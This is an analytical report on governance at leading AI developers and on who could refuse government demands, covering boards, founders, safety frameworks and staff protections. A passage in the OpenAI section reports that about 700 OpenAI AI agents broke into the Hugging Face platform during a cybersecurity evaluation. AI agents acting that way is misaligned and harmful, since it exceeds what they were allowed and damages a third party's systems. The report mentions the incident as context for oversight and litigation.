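Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman over what he called the theft of a charity. He wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit arm and remove Altman. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the Foundation really controls the company.

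Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee has real authority over releases. It is weaker evidence about government demands, because a company gives up much less by delaying a release for more testing than by defying the Pentagon. The lack of resistance may also mean that the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

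Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently, testifying that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny its power over the company. Still, a chair who thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a grant-maker may not think to bring it a demand from the Pentagon.

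Documents from the trial also showed that OpenAI's leaders have many outside interests. Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion-power company Helion, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the recapitalisation. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held equity.

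These stakes matter for both capture and coercion. An official who wanted OpenAI to drop a safeguard could offer to help Helion, or threaten to obstruct it, without mentioning OpenAI in any document. Nothing in the trial showed that an official had done either.

### Whether the Foundation is independent

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony partly rebuts this, because if the committee delayed two models, it did impose something, although OpenAI has not said which models or why.

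The objection to the overlapping boards is harder to answer. If nine people approve a concession as directors of the company, the Foundation can undo it only if some of them change their minds when they sit as directors of the charity. By Tsebelis's reasoning, the second veto adds very little. The overlap does help in one way, because the Foundation's directors do not depend on reports from a separate board. OpenAI has largely given up independence for this access to information. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but may never hear of a demand.

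The Foundation also seems to have few people to help it act on what it knows. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The committee consists of part-time directors. When OpenAI reorganised it in 2024, its members besides Kolter were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired army general. If all three still serve, Kolter and Christiano are two of its five members.

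Business ties add to the doubt. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that are prominent OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. The agreement with California requires most directors of the OpenAI company to be independent but lets that company's board decide who qualifies.

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. If the committee did not know, executives could presumably also keep an official's quiet request from it.

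OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Its fullest answer since has been Christiano's appointment in September 2026. Announcing it, the OpenAI Foundation said the committee governs safety and security across all of OpenAI, and that governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a board that wanted only agreement would be unlikely to choose him.

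*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum because the agreement required a second Foundation-only director by late October. Both views can be right. Christiano makes it more likely that someone will object to a dangerous concession, but two of the 11 directors still cannot stop one unless the committee has jurisdiction and votes with them.

### The attorneys general as enforcers and as officials

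Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state, and the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiary is all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Either can sue the Foundation's directors for betraying its mission. No public official has a similar enforcement role over Anthropic's trust.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware matter most if everyone inside OpenAI has failed to refuse a demand. Suppose Altman removed a safeguard in return for a federal subsidy to Helion, and both boards approved. Shareholders would have little reason to complain if the deal was profitable, but an attorney general could still sue. The two offices have already influenced OpenAI's plans, and without their pressure the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company. OpenAI's senior executives must also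 be available to meet California's attorney general quarterly.

However, the enforcers are themselves government officials, and some of what California obtained had little to do with the mission. The memorandum's first term keeps both headquarters in the state, and its preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. During his review, Attorney General Rob Bonta also talked to Altman about children's use of ChatGPT and found the company responsive, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The final memorandum included a term on reducing risks to teenagers.

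Few people would object to that request, and protecting children is part of Bonta's job. But an official whose approval a company needs can get it to consider almost any request. A less scrupulous successor could ask OpenAI to make ChatGPT's answers about the governor more favorable, and mention in the same meeting that the Foundation's accounts might need further review.

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face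 hack*, 2026).

The suit relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which Bonta could also use against a developer with no charity above it. But a parent that can overrule the company gives officials a second party to pressure. Naming the Foundation puts the charity's own money at risk, and its directors would have to back the company in refusing a settlement. The Florida Attorney General also named the Foundation in a consumer-protection suit.

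Neither attorney general answers to the president, so state enforcement can make it easier to refuse federal pressure. If federal officials demanded control of the company, the Foundation's directors could reply that agreeing would breach their deal with California, and that Bonta could take them to court in San Francisco. That answer would work best against a threat not backed by a legal order, because a valid federal order overrides conflicting state law. The Defense Production Act also shields companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying with orders under it.

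Federal officials can also put pressure on the parent. Losing its federal tax exemption would be expensive for the Foundation, although a statute bars the president and White House staff from asking for an audit of a particular taxpayer. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, and the House Oversight Committee is investigating Altman's business dealings. OpenAI will also need the Securities and Exchange Commission to clear its prospectus before it can sell shares. Because all of these powers have proper uses, an improper threat to use one is hard to prove.

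Christiano has a more direct tie, as he remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, which administers priority orders for industry under the Defense Production Act. He has promised to recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which keeps his OpenAI role from influencing the government's work. But the Foundation announced no matching recusal for when the committee considers a demand from the administration that employs him. His experience could help the committee recognize a weak technical argument from officials, but those officials could also dismiss him from his government post.

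## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: control by a founder or a parent company

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Meta and xAI are each run by a founder who holds most of the votes. Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Google, and the two founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, together hold most of the votes there. A government demand therefore goes either to a founder whom investors cannot dismiss, at Meta and xAI, or to managers who have many other businesses to protect, at Google.

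### Who holds the votes

In April 2026 Larry Page held 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they have a majority of 52.7%. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, against one for a Class A share. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, has less than 1% of the votes, so he runs the company only as long as the board and the founders want him to. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge. Hassabis reports to Pichai and is not on Alphabet's board.

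Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. He controls a majority of the votes, according to Meta's annual report, which the Illinois State Treasurer (2026) quoted in a letter to fellow shareholders. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by PRI, puts his share of the votes above 61%. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. In 2025 he hired Alexandr Wang to be chief AI officer and report to him.

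xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company acquired it in February 2026, and that Musk already controlled both. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to use the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

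SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk has about 82% of the votes, and SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* gives holders of his class of stock the right to elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of that class can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he can't be removed without his own vote. He is also the chief technical officer, so he outranks whoever manages the AI work.

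| Developer | Who controls the vote | Whom the head of AI answers to | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they agree | Pichai | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | The board in law, Zuckerberg in practice |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Musk |

### Whether a board committee reviews government use

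None of the three companies is known to have a board committee whose stated job is to review how governments use its models. Alphabet comes closest with its Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, in which three independent directors oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to records and employees, so it could examine a Pentagon contract. But it met only once in 2025, and the same three directors also make up the audit committee.

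Shareholders asked Alphabet in 2026 to give a committee formal oversight of AI and its effects on human rights. They complained that the October changes had removed civil and human rights from the committees' charters. The board replied that all ten directors oversee AI and that broad charters let committees respond flexibly. This arrangement is reasonable for supervising strategy but less useful during a three-day ultimatum, because no one in particular is responsible for checking whether the company has received one.

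Another proposal concerned Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its shareholder sponsors said Google had accepted terms that limit its ability to restrict how that government uses the service. If they are right, Google gave up part of its authority to refuse when it signed, and no committee could recover it without breaking the contract. In its reply, the board described Google Cloud's risk council and its safeguards against excessive government requests for customer data, but did not discuss Nimbus. All ten shareholder proposals failed in June. Two founders held more than half the votes, so the proposals could hardly have passed without their support.

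Alphabet also has an Executive Committee for high-level business and strategic matters, made up of Page, Brin and Pichai. It held no meetings in 2025. In an emergency, the committee could meet within an hour, bringing Pichai together with the two people who control whether he stays chief executive, but it includes no independent director.

Meta argues that a lead independent director and independent committees provide enough oversight of Zuckerberg, according to a summary by Boardroom Alpha. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion. The settlement required one of those committees, a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not appoint or remove on his own. A company can therefore have protected decision-makers even when its founder holds a majority of the votes. This committee might reasonably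 look at an official's request for users' messages, but military use of Meta's models is well outside its subject.

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some governance rules, and SpaceX intends to use those exemptions. Nasdaq does not require any listed company to have a committee on government use of its products. If SpaceX's directors set one up, Musk could replace the directors who sat on it.

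### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders foresaw that a parent company might want to use their work in ways they would refuse. When Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman obtained promises that Google would not put their technology to military use and would set up an ethics board. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that an agreement made at the time of the sale would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

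The founders then spent years seeking more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company". In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. DeepMind would stay inside Google, and an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review its work.

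DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. The founders could have refused Google's money before the sale, but afterwards they depended on it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Google also owned all of DeepMind's shares, and under English law a majority shareholder can remove a company's directors. The founders could still threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and most of the staff.

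DeepMind's review board fails the first condition for an effective veto, because the parent company chooses the reviewers. The Google executives on the board may well have given honest advice about dangerous research, but they were poorly placed to stop Google from accepting a government contract that other executives wanted.

Independence alone might not have kept DeepMind's technology from the Pentagon. Google would probably have wanted a licence to the technology in return for funding, and could then have sold a licensed model to the Pentagon itself. To prevent this, DeepMind would have needed a licence that banned military use and directors willing to sue their main funder. The 2023 merger made separating DeepMind from Google much harder, because the combined laboratory builds the Gemini models used throughout Google's products.

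### How Google made and unmade a refusal

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017, and the public found out in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Pichai to pull out. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

Six days later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles. It also lacked some of the certifications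 the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

Google's military business grew again while the ban was in force. In December 2022 it was one of four companies to win a place on a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. The principles did not forbid ordinary cloud services, but each such contract gave Google more to lose if it later refused the Pentagon something else.

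On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of banned applications. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change and wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on goals that include national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, commitments that leave much more room for interpretation than a ban on weapons.

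No official is known to have demanded the revision, so it is not evidence of coercion. Hassabis, who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling his company, may have changed his mind as the world changed. The episode is better evidence of how fragile the original refusal was. Senior executives adopted it under pressure from staff and later dropped it without needing the consent of shareholders, an outside trustee or a regulator. Officials who wanted it gone would have had to persuade only Google's management. In 2026, after Google had dropped the list, the board assured shareholders that the principles first published in 2018 "continue to guide" the company. Google later accepted Pentagon terms of the kind Anthropic refused.

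Meta made a similar change in November 2024. The usage policy for its Llama models prohibited military use, and the company announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Meta publishes the models' weights for anyone to download. Once a government has a copy, Meta can object to a use or sue over the licence, but it cannot switch the model off.

### What officials can threaten or offer a founder

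A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse a demand without worrying that frightened investors will replace him. This protects him much less if officials can threaten something else he cares about, and Musk has many other interests they could threaten.

The US government supplied 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion. Citing the prospectus, 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) notes that the government can cancel contracts at its convenience and declare the company ineligible for new ones. SpaceX also has more than $6 billion in contracts with the US Space Force, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If officials threatened the launch contracts to get a safeguard removed from Grok, xAI's model, and Musk refused,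 he would be risking a large, established business to protect a restriction in one that loses money.

SpaceX also needs licences from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch rockets and from the Federal Communications Commission to use radio spectrum. Musk's own pay depends on both, so a slow launch licence would hurt him personally. He holds a billion restricted shares that vest only if SpaceX meets a series of market-value targets and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars.

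The government also depends on SpaceX. *SpaceX and the Evolving Defense-Industrial Problem* describes how a market with few suppliers and one dominant buyer gives power to both the contractor and the state. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Musk could probably refuse more government demands than most chief executives if he wanted to.

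Musk may not want to refuse a government demand. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) describes his closeness to the administration as hard to separate from the importance of federal business to SpaceX. Renaming a division to suit the president is a minor concession, so it is weak evidence of how Musk would respond to an important demand. But officials can offer him favours across several industries in return for his agreement.

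Shareholders would struggle to challenge such a bargain. SpaceX's bylaws let them sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of its shares, which would have cost about $53 billion at the offering price. In Delaware, a single share can be enough. Texas law, which governs SpaceX, presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith. A shareholder has to overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A secret exchange of a safeguard for a personal favour might well qualify, but shareholders would first have to find out about it.

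Threats to a founder can be personal. In a 2024 book Trump, then a candidate, wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal in that year's election. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump said "probably". Zuckerberg gave other reasons, including mistakes by the fact-checkers, and Trump had an interest in taking credit. Meta's shareholders and users cannot tell which account is right, and no one else at the company had enough votes to overrule Zuckerberg.

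### What a parent company has to lose

Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025. The Pentagon's 2025 AI agreement with Google was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.05% of that, so Alphabet could lose the whole contract with little effect on its finances. A small laboratory that depended on the same contract might have to comply with a government demand in order to keep it.

But officials can threaten more than the contract. If they could credibly endanger even 1% of Alphabet's revenue, $4 billion would be at risk, twenty times the contract's value. They have many ways to try. The Justice Department has won rulings that Google illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising technology market, and it asked judges to order the sale of the Chrome browser and an advertising exchange. Federal agencies also buy Google's cloud services, review its acquisitions and negotiate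 with foreign governments that want to tax or fine it.

A laboratory's leaders can lose the authority to refuse a government demand even when nobody overrules them on safety. Hassabis and his colleagues know best what Gemini can do and where it fails, but Google Cloud negotiates with government customers, and Pichai has to weigh the laboratory's objections against the interests of Alphabet's other businesses, including Search, YouTube and Android. He could agree that a military use was unwise and still decide that refusing it would hurt those businesses too much.

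Alphabet's size gives it one advantage against capture, because a deal that helped Pichai personally would have to pass through more lawyers, managers and independent directors than a similar deal at SpaceX. Alphabet's audit committee must also approve transactions in which executives have a personal interest. That rule would cover a contract with a company Pichai owned, but not an official's promise to treat Google leniently in an antitrust case, because that favour would go to Alphabet itself. Its directors could lawfully decide to give up a safeguard in exchange.

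## Safety leadership and staff: what they can block

Safety officers and committees at the leading developers help decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Their written powers rarely cover what a government does with the model afterwards. Engineers and researchers have few written powers, but a chief executive who agrees to a government demand often needs them to carry it out.

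### Who recommends and who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests models for catastrophic dangers and chooses safeguards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff experts | Safety Advisory Group | The laboratory's safety staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils |
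| How the board learns of it | Receives each approved report | Its safety committee can demand reports | No route set out |
| Who can overrule the decision | The board | The board | Google's management |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. The officer arguably has a veto because the two decide together, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between them and does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. Both are co-founders and members of the Founder LLC, so neither is independent of the founders, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would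 find either much harder to push aside than an ordinary employee.

Directors and trustees normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a high level of risk across the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this as a special case. The approval requirement gives the trust a veto that it lacks over government contracts. It could matter if officials pressed Anthropic to release a dangerous model because rivals had released similar ones. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to require an outside review of a Risk Report, but reviewers get 30 days, far longer than an ultimatum might allow.

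The employees in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group review test results and safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they make recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, with or without their advice. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks their chair. The group makes the final decision only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It has no stated right of appeal to the board, although the board can reverse the chief executive's decision and the board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information.

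OpenAI has been changing these arrangements. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the head of Preparedness among the few people who could propose changes to that document. In August, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that month that the company was revising its safety rules after its Astra model neared a critical cyber-risk threshold.

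Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council. It named no officer comparable to Anthropic's and gave dissenting researchers no route to Alphabet's board.

### Which government demands the frameworks reach

The frameworks deal mainly with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape control or greatly accelerate AI research. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes mass surveillance or weapons that fire without human involvement among its main risk categories. Anthropic covers such uses in a separate usage policy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a demand like Hegseth's, to drop two contractual restrictions, would probably not need the officer's consent.

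The frameworks are more useful if officials want a different model or a copy of one. OpenAI's covers any significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, if the change makes earlier safety reports inapplicable. Its examples include releasing the weights and allowing fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. If the Pentagon asked for a version of ChatGPT's model that would help design pathogens, the Safety Advisory Group ought to review the request. But OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, which means it may give a dangerous capability to users it trusts not to misuse it. Officials could argue that the military is such a user.

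Anthropic's policy could also reveal a concession to the government after the fact. The company promises either to keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next one. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so they might learn within about six months that Anthropic had weakened a safeguard at an official's request, unless the details were classified. The public version can omit anything covered by national security restrictions.

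These procedures can restrain a company when its leaders support them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI paused some work and slowed Astra's development in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI accepted this substantial overhead, but no official is known to have been pressing it to skip the safeguards.

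### What staff can delay or refuse to carry out

A lawyer can delete restrictions from a contract without an engineer's help, but retraining a model to remove built-in restraints takes skilled researchers, and delivering its weights takes people with access to them. Building a restriction into the model as well as the contract therefore gives more employees a chance to slow its removal.

An engineer can ask for the instruction in writing and send it to the general counsel before acting. The head of deployment can insist on the usual safety tests. A researcher can decline the work, forcing managers to find someone else. Each of these steps gives directors or a judge more time, and a written request creates a record that a captured chief executive would rather avoid. But delaying a valid order could put the company in breach of the law.

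Access rules also make it harder for one person to act alone. In security plans dating from 2024, Anthropic (2026) described requiring authorisation from several people, a stated justification and temporary permissions for access to model weights. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights. Such rules work well against a thief or an executive acting in secret, but less well against an open instruction from management. If any two of 30 authorised engineers can approve a transfer, two can send the weights to the Pentagon even if the other 28 refuse. The rule would become a veto only if the company required the consent of particular people whom management could not replace.

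Anthropic recommends stricter controls once AI can automate AI research. Developers would then probably need to prevent all employees, including the chief executive, from getting around internal rules on model use. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. Without such controls, leaders can bypass the people responsible for safety, as Yahoo's did in 2015 when engineers built an email scanner without telling the security chief.

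### What protects staff who object

California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, but not for a reason the law forbids. The state's Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, and employees who refuse to take part in a violation. It would protect an engineer who refused to hand over users' messages without the required legal process, but probably not one who refused to help remove a restriction on lawful surveillance.

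California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so this protection is of little use in most disputes about military AI.

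Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report violations of law related to a Defense Department contract, abuses of authority relating to one, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They may report to members of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others. This law is better suited to reporting an improper threat from an official. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or allow anyone to share classified information with people who lack clearance.

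In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, unless the disclosure is itself a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Anthropic also promises to let staff report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, give the board quarterly updates on these reports, and protect those who make them from retaliation. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, whom officials are most likely to pressure. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion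 has not resolved, but gives them no power to stop the work.

### What exposes them

A wrongly dismissed employee may win in court, but usually long after the company has met the government demand. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This suggests that an internal channel offers limited safety, but it does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most people probably report internally first.

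Foreign staff risk more by refusing. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses their job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. The government making the demand also decides on the researcher's next visa.

Non-citizens are generally ineligible for security clearances, so classified work falls mostly to US citizens with clearances. The engineers among them are best placed to block a classified demand. They have less to fear from immigration officials, but the government could revoke their clearances, which could end their part in the work and perhaps their jobs.

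### The letters and resignations of 2026

In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted almost 400 signatures from Google employees when the total passed 450. Fortune (2026) later put the total at nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost a thousand.

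The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini. Staff from rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

The letters did not prevent either company from making a deal. Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would not allow its models in autonomous weapons, but according to an account in The Atlantic relayed by Hvylya, he was already negotiating with the Pentagon. He announced an agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The nearly 100 OpenAI employees who signed the letter asked him to hold a position without knowing what he had already offered.

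OpenAI then changed its terms. In early March Altman said the company would add wording to bar the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and he conceded that it had rushed the deal. Customers and commentators had also objected, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, still resigned over the agreement. Fortune named no one else who left over the dispute.

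Google is not known to have changed anything in response to its employees' protests. More than 600 employees urged Pichai to reject a classified contract that allowed the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract in late April (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). By early May, around a thousand people, roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, had signed an open letter to management against military uses.

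In 2018 a staff letter helped end Google's part in Project Maven. A person interviewed by Fortune (2026) in May said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google had also dropped its ban on weapons work by then, so employees could no longer accuse management of breaking a published promise.

### Whether leaders' own appointees can check them

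Safety staff do not meet the first condition for an effective veto, because the leaders they would check appoint them and can dismiss them. A chief executive who wants to comply with a government demand can replace anyone who objects, or can reorganise the work as OpenAI did with its Preparedness team. Kaplan is a partial exception, but his job security comes from being a founder rather than from the office he took over in 2024.

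However, dismissing these people may harm the developer more than listening to them, because few researchers know how to train a frontier model and rivals would gladly hire them. That gives them real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense if enough of them act together. When OpenAI's employees helped reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023, about nine in ten had threatened to leave. The nearly 100 who signed the 2026 letter were a small minority of a company that had grown to several thousand people, and signing a letter is a much weaker threat than resigning.

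Safety staff's expertise matters most when officials make a technical claim. If officials insisted that removing a cyber safeguard was harmless, and the Safety Advisory Group had found otherwise in writing, Altman would have to justify to the board's committee, and possibly to an attorney general, why he was overruling the group. Technical expertise counts for much less when officials want a contract to permit surveillance that is already legal. An engineer may have good reasons to object, but the chief executive has no special need to defer to an engineer on that question.

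Researchers may also become easier to replace. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold at which its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A company whose models reached that threshold could lose every researcher who objected and still retrain a model for the Pentagon.

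## How two US government demands of 2026 were decided

The US government made two major demands of Anthropic in 2026, and the company refused the first and obeyed the second. In February it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government punished it. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but switched both models off within hours. Dario Amodei was chief executive both times, so the different responses probably had more to do with the demands than with who was answering them.

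### The Pentagon's demand and Amodei's refusal

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on the department's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations. The company kept only two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

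The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. According to a court declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to go beyond either limit. Michael took this as a claim to "an approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the limits. If Michael's account is correct, someone at Anthropic would have had to take that call and decide within minutes, perhaps without knowing the classified details. A fixed limit would remove the need for that decision but allow no exception for an unforeseen emergency.

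Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February for less than an hour. One defence official told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it cordial. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. He also complained that Anthropic had questioned its partner Palantir about Claude's part in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied that Anthropic had done so.

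Hegseth then threatened to impose the supply-chain designation or invoke the Defense Production Act, and set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday. The designation would come with a ban on working with any other federal agency. Before the meeting, an official had admitted to Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

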